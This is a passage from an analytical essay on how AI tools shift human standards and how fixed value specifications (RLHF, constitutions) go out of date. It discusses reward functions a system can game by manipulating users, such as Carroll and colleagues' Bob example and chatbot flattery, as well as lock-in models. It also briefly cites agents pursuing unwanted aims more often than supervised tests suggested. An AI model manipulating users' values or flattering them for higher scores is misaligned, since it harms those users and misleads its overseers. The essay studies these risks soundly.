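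### Are the standards of mathematics changing?

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, have always changed. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols and later accepted proofs that depended on computers. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems without having digested their proofs.

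Nguyen is right that the standard for accepting a proof has changed, but that doesn't mean mathematicians care less about understanding. They can accept a long proof as correct and still look for a shorter one that shows why the result is true. More than twenty years before AI could prove anything of this difficulty, William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the real work of mathematicians is to advance human understanding. So AI did not create this value, and the declaration is better evidence that it has lasted than that it is new.

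*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) takes this view further. It calls human understanding the real product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs the residue. This resembles the argument for pistols in duelling, because in both cases a new tool separated two things that usually came together. Mathematicians who admired someone for solving a hard problem can now ask whether they admired the solution or the insight.

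But people don't always reward what they say they value. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher who also responded to the declaration in Proofs and Prompts, agrees that understanding is what matters, but points out that universities count papers and citations. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing a lot of it. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to demand changes in how mathematicians judge each other.

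In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman wants mathematicians to develop new standards for publication and promotion, and new ways to evaluate results that are correct and important but that people can't fully understand. According to Willison (2026), Tao told *IEEE Spectrum* in June that he expects large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. If mathematicians adopted such ideas, they might come to respect choosing good questions and explaining proofs more than solving problems. Both were already on Tao's 2007 list, so the main change would be in how much each quality counts, which is the kind of change Swierstra describes.

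Mathematicians have also tried to defend standards they think AI companies are breaking. The Leiden Declaration, a statement from a workshop in the Netherlands, asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to keep authorship human. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University describes its aim as protecting "proof, attribution, and the quest for insight" (IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*). The Association for Human Mathematics has gone further, calling on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

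Much of the anger is about credit. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. In a dispute over one of OpenAI's summer results, a mathematician told Scientific American that the company's press release had ignored two important recent papers, although he thought its mathematicians had tried to credit earlier work properly. If mathematicians stop discussing unfinished ideas because they fear a company will use those ideas, they will lose some of the cooperation that makes mathematics a practice.

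OpenAI says its future releases should include better explanations and citations. That would answer the complaint that the papers are impossible to read, and possibly some complaints about credit. It would not help people like van Doorn, who wanted to find the answer themselves.

### Losing old skills and learning new ones

The philosopher Shannon Vallor offers a way to think about which of these losses matter most by extending the idea of "deskilling" to moral skills in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Sociologists had long used the term for what happens to craft workers when machines take over the difficult parts of their jobs. Vallor thinks people can't develop practical wisdom without repeated practice at noticing what a situation requires and responding well. A robot that looks after an elderly parent, for instance, may take away the work through which a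 son or daughter would have learned to care well. She doesn't think technology has to do this, and argues that some tools could help people become more skilled.

Paying patient attention to a dull screen for someone else's sake is close to a moral skill, even if spotting an adenoma is not. Reviewing a colleague's code takes honesty and tact as well as knowledge of programming. Vallor would therefore want to know whether the Polish doctors became less attentive in general, and whether reviewers who approve so much code without comment become less willing to criticise anyone. We can't tell from the studies, though He et al. found that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, which gives some reason to doubt the second worry.

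The University of Edinburgh's *Missing the point* argues that students who use AI uncritically may get their degrees but miss the intellectual development that studying offers, like the child in MacIntyre's example who cheats at chess. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that students who ask AI for explanations may miss much less than those who ask for answers.

On the opposing view, people lose old skills all the time and learn new ones that are just as good. Nguyen's example is working out the time and a ship's longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge. Atomic clocks and GPS now do it for us, and he says we don't regret the convenience. That is true of most people, but elders in Igloolik worried about what younger hunters were losing to GPS, because the elders saw finding the way as part of knowing the land.

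When a new skill replaces an old one, the product can be just as good even though the person doing the work has lost something the new skill doesn't replace. A programmer who directs several AI systems may produce better software than she did alone and find the job more interesting, or she may spend her day approving code she barely reads. We need to know which is happening to judge whether she is better off.

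New skills may also depend on old ones. He and colleagues cite research finding that experienced developers are still the best at checking and debugging AI's code. They learned to do this partly by writing code themselves. If beginners skip that stage, they may never become good at the work that is supposed to replace it. But pilots, surgeons and programmers have learned to use machines their teachers never had, and beginners may learn to check AI's work another way. Researchers could test this by following two groups of beginners for several years, one that writes code and one that skips that stage, and asking both to find faults in the same AI-written programs.

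### How could we tell that standards had changed?

Such a study would still measure skill. To find out whether standards had changed, researchers would need to learn whether AI had changed what practitioners judge to be good. Declarations are weak evidence of this. Famous people wrote the mathematics declarations during a heated dispute, and they may not judge ordinary papers the way they say they would.

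A better approach would be to ask practitioners to judge the same pieces of work every few years. Mathematicians, for example, could compare two correct proofs of one theorem, a short one that is hard to follow and a longer one that explains why the theorem is true, without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote each one. Researchers could then see whether heavy AI users change their preferences more than people who hardly use it. Comparing fields that adopted AI at different times, as He and colleagues compared developers, would help separate AI's effect from other changes.

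Researchers would also have to distinguish a new standard from new information. Go players who stop praising a move because they have learned that it loses may still have the same standard. So researchers should show players pairs of moves that a strong program rates as equally good, and ask which is better and why. If players used to choose the bold move and now choose the safe one, better information about winning can't be the whole explanation. Doctors could similarly compare two examinations that were equally good for the patient.

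People's answers should match what they do, and researchers could check this by looking at which papers win prizes, what teachers tell beginners and what programmers write in their spare time, when no manager is measuring their output. Old records would help too, because nobody ran these tests before AI arrived. Go has some of the best records, since experts published commentaries on professional games for decades before 2016. A strong program can now identify which of the moves those experts called beautiful were mistakes, and researchers could ask today's professionals whether they still find those moves beautiful.

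## What goes wrong when an AI system is given a fixed account of human values?

If developers had used expert commentaries from before 2016 as examples of good advice for an AI system that teaches Go, the system would still tell pupils not to invade a corner early at the 3–3 point. That advice is now out of date, even though the system would have learned it correctly from the commentaries.

The same thing can happen when developers try to tell a system what people value. They can write down principles, as in Constitutional AI, where a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list. They can also let the system learn from people's choices, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the AI system to produce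 answers that the reward model scores highly. The list and the reward model are both value specifications, and both stay the same until somebody revises them.

### How a specification goes out of date

Words can acquire new meanings. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) imagines a system that learns to value transparency when people take this to mean explaining its reasoning clearly. Later, the system can write clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. People now have to distinguish a clear explanation from a faithful one, but the original examples don't show which of the two people wanted, because nobody had needed to choose.

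He makes a similar point about consent. At first, an assistant has a user's consent if the user explicitly approves an action. After relying on the assistant for years, users may approve things they would once have refused, and the assistant may have encouraged them to trust it because trusting users are easier to help. Users still explicitly approve each action, but developers may have wanted more than that when they told the assistant to respect consent.

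The examples used to teach a value can go out of date even when its wording doesn't. Suppose developers taught a system what a careful colonoscopy is by giving it the records of doctors who had high adenoma detection rates before they used AI. The system would go on treating a high rate as a sign of care even after doctors started using AI.

An AI system can also change the practice it learned from. A system that learned to value solutions from mathematicians' prizes and citations would produce a great many of them. Solutions would then no longer indicate new understanding, as they did when people awarded those prizes. So a more capable system can make its own specification outdated sooner. Spizzirri calls this the extended frame problem, after an old puzzle in AI about how a system can work out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged.

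How serious this problem is depends partly on which reading of tools is right. On the instrumental reading, developers can keep "help people win at Go" and update the advice. On the realisation reading, the specification's general statements will still be true, but its examples will mislead. On the constitutive reading, the specification may have no term for a new good, such as a personal best.

### Does retraining solve the problem?

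Spizzirri thinks that collecting new data and retraining the system is not enough, and his argument combines the extended frame problem with two older problems. David Hume observed that facts about what people do never establish what they ought to do. A record of someone preferring one answer to another doesn't show whether they had a deep ethical reason or were just in a hurry. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common scale, so there are no correct weights for a developer to find.

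According to Spizzirri, the usual remedies for these problems interfere with each other. Developers can collect more examples of people's choices, but those choices express conflicting values. They can keep several objectives separate instead of adding them up, but the objectives change meaning as people use the system. He calls this combination the specification trap. He doesn't object to specifications as such, since every government and moral code has them, but he thinks they become a trap when they stop changing in response to the activity they govern.

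In his view, retraining only replaces one "dead snapshot" with a fresher one. People express their new preferences in the old vocabulary, and between updates the system still works towards a fixed target. He admits that the case for continual updating is partly correct and moves in the right direction.

The argument about vocabulary is weaker than it looks, because people's vocabulary changes too. Spizzirri can explain the difference between a clear explanation and a faithful one, and so could the people who compare answers for a developer. A hospital that asks every year which examinations found the most growths will only get new data about an old question, but if it starts asking which examinations protected patients, a system could learn the new standard from the answers. So retraining can work once someone notices that the question needs to change, though more data won't make anyone notice.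 Some questions are also hard to answer by comparing outputs, such as whether an explanation is faithful, which people can't judge without knowing what happened inside the model.

The problem of values going out of date between updates is a matter of degree. Swimsuit rules also stay fixed between revisions, and swimmers manage. Spizzirri accepts that frequent updates can keep the gap tolerable for tools that people supervise closely, but he worries that autonomous systems might exploit it faster than developers can close it. As evidence, he cites research by Lynch and others in which models acting as agents pursued unwanted aims much more often than supervised tests had suggested. That result is alarming, but it doesn't show that an out-of-date account of values was the cause.

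Hume's point applies to new data as much as to old, but it also applies to people. A friend or a coach learns what we care about from what we say and do, yet we don't conclude that they can never know. Spizzirri would reply that a person's values form through dealing with others and are not a target that someone else keeps replacing. He wants AI systems that can revise their concepts in a similar way, and says it is an open question whether anyone can build such a system.

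A more serious problem with retraining is that new data show what people want now, and the system may have helped make them want it. Developers would face this problem even if they could retrain a system instantly and ask all the right questions.

### Systems that gain by changing people

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formulates this problem mathematically. In the standard framework, a Markov decision process, a system chooses actions to maximize total reward, and one fixed function determines the reward for each action. In the paper's version, called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, the function depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

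In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then stops, he goes back to his usual views. Bob's opinion of each action depends on which views he holds at the time.

| | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his usual views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

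Suppose the system's reward at each step is the score Bob would give at that moment. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 at first, because Bob still has his usual views and hates it, but then earns 100 twice, for a total of 100. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 100 and showing him conspiracy theories earns 800. Doing nothing is better only if the system plans for two steps or fewer. Nobody has to design the system to manipulate Bob, because changing him is the best way to get a high score.

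Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems come close to this when developers train them to maximise clicks over time, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They compare RLHF to a rule that uses the person's final opinion. That rule is even worse for Bob, because a system can gain by changing him in a single step. The rule could also help explain why chatbots flatter people, if flattery makes people more likely to prefer the answer they have just read.

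A system that kept using the values Bob started with would leave him alone if he wasn't yet a conspiracy theorist. But if he already was one when developers learned his values, the system would keep him one, and pull him back if he began to change his mind. Retraining might not help, because each time developers asked Bob what he wanted, he would ask for more conspiracy theories. This problem supports Spizzirri's conclusion about retraining better than his argument about vocabulary does.

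Developers therefore face a dilemma. A system held to the values people had at the start may keep those values from changing, but one that follows people's values as they change may gain by changing them itself.

The dilemma also shows how AI systems differ from most of the tools in earlier sections. The watch changed what the running club cared about, but it didn't adjust itself to make runners easier to please. Developers could train a coaching app to keep runners satisfied. The app could more easily give runners a slightly better time every week than a thrilling race up a hill, so it could keep them satisfied by teaching them to care about pace. Their satisfaction would then seem to confirm that the app was serving them.

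### Eight ways to choose whose values count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which version of a person a system should serve. They test some of these rules on another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him, but he will hate the life once he is a poet.

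| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by changing Bob |
| The person's at the end | What the person wanted earlier counts for nothing |
| The person's at the start | Bob may stay a conspiracy theorist, and Derek ends up miserable |
| The one the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on it, and Derek still ends up miserable |
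| The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| The person's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | The system is less capable and can still gain from quick forms of influence |
| One version that developers choose as correct | Developers have to know which version that is |
| Every version the person could become, all of whom must find the system at least as good as doing nothing | There may be nothing they all accept |

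Planning only one step ahead protects Bob, but it can lead a recommender system to choose clickbait. Misleading headlines get clicks immediately but make users trust the system less later, and only a system that plans further ahead would take that loss of trust into account. Carroll and colleagues found no planning length that removes every incentive to influence people.

The last rule in the table is their own proposal for avoiding harm to any version of a person, and it would protect Bob. But they also describe Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch, looking at her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge while she is tired, but once she has some energy she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her next time too. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so the rule forbids the nudge as well. Many people would want the system to treat Bob and Diana differently,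 but it can't distinguish them by their scores.

These examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues made up the numbers. They prove that each of the eight rules can go wrong, but not that it often would, or that no other rule could do better. The examples also assume that the system already knows every version of the person, which makes the problem easier than it is. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without having a theory of how to do it. The comparison is encouraging only up to a point, because a friend who helped Diana off the couch would usually have no reason to make her easier to please, and would have known her long enough to guess whether she would be grateful.

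Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, builds on this work in a broader argument against treating alignment as a problem researchers can solve permanently. He uses the term "performative target shift" for cases in which a system's actions change the values by which people will later judge it. For example, people who talk to AI systems every day may gradually become more willing to let them act on their own. A system that seemed too independent at release might then seem acceptable, even though it hasn't changed.

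Großmann also thinks we should judge a system by a target that people set in advance. If people can decide after a bad outcome what they had wanted all along, they can call almost any failure misalignment, and nobody can test the claim. A fixed target is sensible for working out who is responsible, but a system could meet it perfectly while serving a standard its users gave up years ago. Großmann finds the suggestion that AI systems should follow principles people agree on through a fair process more plausible than a single correct set of values, but points out that people would then have to define a fair process.

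This part of his argument doesn't fully support his title. It shows that developers can't finish aligning AI with human values because those values keep changing, but work in medicine and law is never finished either. He accepts that developers can solve narrow problems with clear objectives, and he regards alignment as one useful way of controlling risk.

### A model of people who trail behind

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when many people use personal assistants while the conditions around them change. They represent values as positions in a space, so that a change in values is a movement. The main symbols are these:

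| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *V* | The values a person holds now |
| *M* | The assistant's model of that person's values |
| *E* | The values that would suit present conditions best |
| *v* | The speed at which *E* moves |
| *w* | How quickly people learn from conditions |
| λ | How quickly the assistant updates *M* |
| α | How strongly the assistant pulls the person towards *M* |

They call α "alignment strength", which is an unusual use of the term, as they acknowledge. It stands for how much an assistant that sticks closely to its picture of someone influences that person. For one person and one assistant, the model has two equations:

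change in *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)

Conditions pull people forwards, and the assistant pulls them back towards what it has learned about them, which is always slightly out of date. If *E* moves at a steady speed, *V* and *M* eventually move at the same speed, some distance behind it.

We can work out that distance in two steps. The assistant moves at speed λ(*V* − *M*), and this has to equal *v*, so it trails the person by *v*/λ. The person also has to move at speed *v*. Learning therefore has to supply that speed and also make up for the assistant's backward pull, which is α times *v*/λ. So *w* times the person's distance from *E* equals *v* + α*v*/λ, and the person trails conditions by

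*v*(1 + α/λ)/*w*.

Tomašev and colleagues write the same result as *v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*). If *v* is 0.01, *w* is 0.1 and λ is 0.05, people trail conditions by 0.1 even with no pull from the assistant (α = 0), because learning takes time. If α is 0.2, they trail by 0.5, five times as far. An assistant that updates faster does less harm, as the table shows.

| How quickly the assistant updates | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
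|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| λ = 0 | 0.1 | No limit | No limit |

The last row describes an assistant that never updates. The formula would require dividing by zero in this case, so we go back to the first equation and keep *M* fixed. The person then moves at only *w*/(α + *w*) of the speed of conditions, which is a third if α is 0.2. The gap therefore keeps growing indefinitely, by about 0.0067 at every step.

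People in this model don't abandon an assistant that holds them back. Their chance of using it depends on the distance between the assistant's model and their own values, which is *v*/λ, or 0.2 here, however strong the pull is. At the sensitivity Tomašev and colleagues use in their simulations, people would use the assistant about 82% of the time whether they trailed conditions by 0.1 or 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The person and the assistant agree, so neither gives the other any sign that something is wrong.

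The simulations add random exploration and the influence of neighbours. By default, they model 1,000 people and their assistants over 10,000 steps, with values in 60 dimensions, 40 common to everyone and 20 specific to a group. When conditions drifted steadily, a stronger pull left people further behind and worse off. After a sudden change, people with a stronger pull took longer to recover, especially when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In a shorter run with an extreme shock, people recovered quickly when α was 0.1, but when α was 0.5 they stayed far from the new conditions and kept using their assistants.

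Tomašev and colleagues also consider an assistant that keeps learning about its user but is tied by its developers to a fixed constitution. In one version, two groups need opposite values, +1 and −1, and the constitution sits at 0. Suppose the constitution influences the assistant as strongly as the user does, with α at 0.2 and the other numbers as before. Even if the groups never meet, each settles halfway to the centre, at +0.5 and −0.5. If conditions were also drifting, people would fall further and further behind under the same equations because the constitution would never move. This is also the main fault of an assistant that never updates.

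This result depends on treating a constitution as a single point. Real constitutions contain general principles as well as rules, and a principle like "be honest" may accommodate large changes in what people consider honest. But developers still have to give examples or train the model on particular cases, and these can fix how the model interprets a principle even when the wording would let that interpretation change.

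### Who decides what people should adapt to?

The model's most important assumption is that *E*, the values that would best suit present conditions, is given at every moment. It counts people as worse off the further their values are from *E*. But when a new tool arrives, people often disagree about which values suit the new conditions best. In the running club, conditions moved towards pace once everyone had a watch. An older member who still loves racing up the hill by feel would count as badly adapted, and an assistant that encouraged her would count as holding her back. The model assumes from the start that she is wrong, so its equations can't be evidence that she is.

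Suppose instead that the old values were right and conditions are getting worse, perhaps because people are becoming more tolerant of cruelty. An assistant that never updates would then protect its users, because they would move towards the new norm only a third as fast. As with Bob and Diana, the mathematics is the same in both cases, but they call for opposite judgements. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, and that a strong attachment to past values may sometimes protect people, for example when a society is losing its respect for human rights.

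The same difficulty affects their proposed solution, an assistant that loosens its pull when its user falls behind. This works well in their simulations, particularly if the assistant also starts to update faster. But the assistant has to measure the distance between *V* and *E*, so it needs to know which values people ought to have. They say a real system would have to rely on indirect signs. The easiest to measure would probably be how well someone gets on with other people, but by that measure a reformer whom everybody dislikes is badly adapted. They also draw on Paul's and Pettigrew's work to argue that an assistant should leave room for a person's future self, but the assistant may help to determine who that self is.

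In some cases we can say what conditions require without assuming the answer. Keyhole surgery, for example, was better by a measure surgeons already accepted, their patients' health. An assistant that kept pulling trainees back to the older standard would have done harm. The model fits cases like this quite well, but it fits much less well where a tool offers a new excellence alongside an old one and nobody has made a mistake.

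The model also shows that, whether or not *E* is right, an assistant that serves people's past values slows every change in those values, good or bad. Developers who leave a specification alone to avoid imposing their own views therefore still affect what people come to value.

This could be hard to notice if institutions follow public opinion. In another version of the model, people's current values also affect conditions. If institutions respond at a rate of 0.1 and the other numbers are the same as in the worked case, conditions advance at half their original speed when α is 0 and at a sixth of it when α is 0.2. In the second case, people trail conditions by only about 0.08 instead of 0.5. Someone who measured the gap might think that people were adapting well, when the whole society had slowed down. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

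### Is there evidence of lock-in?

Value lock-in happens when one set of values becomes so entrenched that correcting it later is hard or impossible. Assistants can cause it only if they can influence people, and experiments show that they can. Tomašev and colleagues cite work by Costello and others, who found that short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Many people would welcome this effect, which is the opposite of what happened to Bob. It also differs from the influence in the model, where assistants pull people back towards their own past views. None of the experiments that Tomašev and colleagues describe measures how strong that pull is.

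*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a related process in which an AI system learns beliefs from its users and passes them back. Suppose a user tells the system what she believes. The system combines this with what everyone else has told it and gives her the result. She treats it as independent evidence, although it partly repeats her own opinion, and becomes more confident. The system then learns from her increased confidence, and the process repeats.

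They prove that, in their model, this makes people settle on a false answer if trust is high enough. Trust is high enough when the number of users, multiplied by how much the system trusts each user and how much each user trusts the system, is greater than 1. With 100 users, both kinds of trust only have to be slightly above 0.1, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Real systems have millions of users, but that doesn't make lock-in certain, because people may give less weight to an opinion from a very large crowd. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the system learns from sources other than its users.

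Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model playing people and another copy playing an expert that based its opinions on theirs. The group ended up close to one extreme on each of four topics from a debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. But the models were following instructions to trust an authority, and people can be more stubborn.

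Qiu and colleagues' evidence about people comes from WildChat, a set of conversations that more than 160,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on ideas related to morality, politics and religion. Over the year, the variety of these ideas fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. If talking to chatbots simply made everyone think alike, we would expect variety to fall in both groups.

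Qiu and colleagues found more consistent results around three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. After each switch, the trend in variety turned downwards on their main measure. This fits the idea that new versions had learned from recent users and were passing those users' views back to them. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures moved in the same direction, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The new versions may have been better at certain tasks, so people asked for those more often.

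Even a clear fall in variety would not prove lock-in, because people might be agreeing on something true, as Go professionals did about the 3–3 point, and might change their minds if they had a reason to. What people type into a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to what they value. Someone who asks for help with a sermon every week may just have found a good way to write sermons, without any change in their beliefs.

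Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users but not others. To detect lock-in, researchers would also have to give both groups a good reason to change their minds and see which group found it harder.

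## How could an AI system serve goods that keep changing?

An AI system that leaves people free to change their values for good reasons has to distinguish those reasons from other causes of change, including its own influence. Suppose two members of the running club used to admire brave runs and now prefer steady ones. One learned from her watch that she often had to walk up the last hill because she had started too fast. The other felt embarrassed when everyone began to post their times online. If developers record only which runs the two women prefer, the data will be the same for both.

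### Recording why people value something

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual ways of specifying values leave out this kind of information. Preferences, such as the choices people make in RLHF, show what someone chose but not why. A person who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious, or she may be under pressure from other people. Written principles can be too loose. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a system instructed to be helpful could supply them so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers.

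Edelman and colleagues want developers to use thick models of value instead, which are structured records of what a value consists in, why people hold it and how it relates to other values. They compare the structure to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without deciding what anyone should say. For example, a developer could accept only criteria that are part of living well, and leave out things people want only as a means, such as wealth. A developer could also accept a norm only if some community really lives by it, or a new value only if it improves on an old one.

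Thick models should help most when a tool breaks the connection between a standard and its purpose. Suppose a record links a high adenoma detection rate to careful examinations, and careful examinations to protecting patients from cancer. Once AI has weakened the first link, a doctor can see from the record which step has failed, which she couldn't do with a list that only includes "high detection rates".

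Edelman and colleagues are less convincing about written principles. Developers can write down their reasons as well as their rules. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models runs to about eighty pages and relies more on reasoning about ethics than on prohibitions. A thick model will usually contain text too, and a language model still has to interpret it. The advantage of a thick model is probably that people can inspect the links between values and correct one of them without rewriting everything. So far this is mostly a hope, as Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

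They also want these models to separate changes that people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. Reflection alone can't do this, since Bob would presumably endorse his conspiracy theories. Their better suggestion is to ask whether the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one, or explains when each of two conflicting values should come first. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as ways of respecting the listener, which would give her a better idea of when each matters. By this test, the runner who learned why she kept walking up the hill has improved her view of good running, while the embarrassed runner probably hasn't.

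This is close to Taylor's way of judging transitions, and it has the same gap. If a runner simply finds that she loves trying to hit a target time, her new value doesn't correct anything, so a system that accepted only corrections would treat a harmless new pleasure as drift.

### Asking people which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, who also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, had already tried to build a model of this kind in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). The earlier paper follows Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". If you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you want it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion counts as a value.

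Their process, Moral Graph Elicitation, has five steps:

1. A participant reads a question that someone might ask a chatbot. One of the three questions in the trial came from a Christian girl considering an abortion.
2. A language model interviews the participant about what a good answer should pay attention to. Some people started by saying that the girl should follow the Bible, and ended up saying that she should have chances to consult mentors with more experience of life.
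3. The participant's answer becomes a values card, a short description of what he or she pays attention to.
4. Participants compare pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser in that situation.
5. The researchers combine these judgements into a moral graph. Each link in the graph records a situation, a value and another value that people consider wiser there. An algorithm can then find the values that come out best.

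Someone could use the best values to write or select a chatbot's answers, but Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later work.

In a trial of the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these women as experts. This is encouraging for practices, because MacIntyre thinks only people with experience of a practice can judge its goods.

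The percentages show that people trusted the process, but not that a model trained on the graph would give better advice. The interviewer may also have influenced the participants. Edelman and colleagues object to plain text partly because users may accept whatever a model suggests, and the same could happen in an interview with a language model. Participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards, but they might have done so even if the interviewer had led them.

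A moral graph can make room for a new tool without discarding what people valued before, because each judgement belongs to a situation. Suppose 30 members of the running club compare two cards, one about staying with a faster runner even when it hurts and the other about saving energy for later. We can invent their judgements:

| Situation | Staying with a faster runner is wiser | Saving energy is wiser |
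|---|---|---|
| Hilly race without watches | 21 | 9 |
| Flat race with watches | 6 | 24 |
| Both together | 27 | 33 |

If we just add up the votes, saving energy wins 33 to 27, and an assistant might recommend it in every situation. The graph keeps the situations separate, so the assistant would still encourage a brave run up the hill.

But somebody has to notice that the watch has created a new situation and ask about it. The votes could also change for a bad reason. After ten years, the 21 might fall to 5 because most members have never raced by feel. In the trial, other participants recognised the values of people with relevant experience as wise. We don't know whether they would if hardly anyone had that experience and most people were used to doing without it.

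Another problem with the definition of values is that someone has to decide which criteria are merely instrumental, and people disagree about this in cases like archery. A clean release of the string is a means of hitting a deer, but it's also part of what archers love about shooting. A process that filtered out every means could lose most of what distinguishes one practice from another.

### Rules that look useless

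A system that learns by watching people, without interviewing them, could make the same mistake. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield imagine an AI system learning to make arrows from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Ethnographers found that Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men fit each arrow to its owner's height, use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine of the arrows. They shot most of their game with a shotgun.

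The Awá treat these habits as rules. If the system's designers assumed that the Awá hunt only for meat, they would conclude that the shotgun had made most of this work pointless, and the system would at least stop smoking the feathers. Bright feathers belong on the headbands and bracelets that men wear in religious rituals, and the Awá associate making fire with masculinity and divinity. One man makes arrows 2.3 metres long, when the usual length is 1.4 to 1.7 metres, and decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

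Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if nobody else gains anything material when a person follows it, though they stress that such rules are not silly to the people who have them. They argue that silly rules help people find out whether their neighbours will enforce important rules, such as keeping promises. People who still object when someone uses the wrong feathers will probably also object when someone breaks a promise.

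In the model, some members of a group punish anyone who breaks a rule and others never do. When an important rule applies, a potential victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. If we ignore the cost of punishing, staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half its members are punishers. Nobody knows the true share, so people have to estimate it from what they see.

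Suppose a group member has met 30 people who punish and 20 who don't. She estimates the share of punishers at 60%, and meeting one more person who doesn't punish lowers her estimate only to 30/51, or about 59%. Now suppose something shakes her confidence, so that her past experience carries only as much weight as 1.2 punishers and 0.8 others. Her estimate is still 60%, but meeting one person who doesn't punish now lowers it to 1.2/3, or 40%. She may then leave a group that was working well. Silly rules give her more chances to see what people do before anything important is at stake.

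Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members after a shock like this. When nine out of ten interactions involved silly rules and enforcement was a small burden, around 75% of the groups survived to the end of the simulation, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse. When most members were in fact not punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members because they no longer benefited from staying. But silly rules helped only when enforcing them was a very small burden. When the burden was greater and there was no shock to recover from, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed first.

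This gives developers a reason to be careful about removing rules that look useless, but it only partly explains the Awá's arrows. The model includes the burden of enforcing a rule but not the four hours a day that men spend following it. In the model, nobody gains anything directly from a silly rule either. If Awá men take pride in a well-made arrow, or find making arrows a good way to spend a morning, the work has internal goods that justify it without any further use.

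Learning a community's rules is also different from enforcing them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open whether machines should help enforce silly rules. For example, an assistant could follow the rule about smoking feathers without joining in when people mock the man with the long arrows.

### Helping a practice without steering it

An assistant that leaves other people's standards alone still needs an aim. In *After Orthogonality*, an essay in The Gradient that builds on MacIntyre, Grietzer suggests the formula "promote x x-ingly". People who care about mathematics try to advance it by doing good mathematics, and people who care about a friendship deepen it by being good friends. A scientist who used bribery and threats to spread true claims would still damage science.

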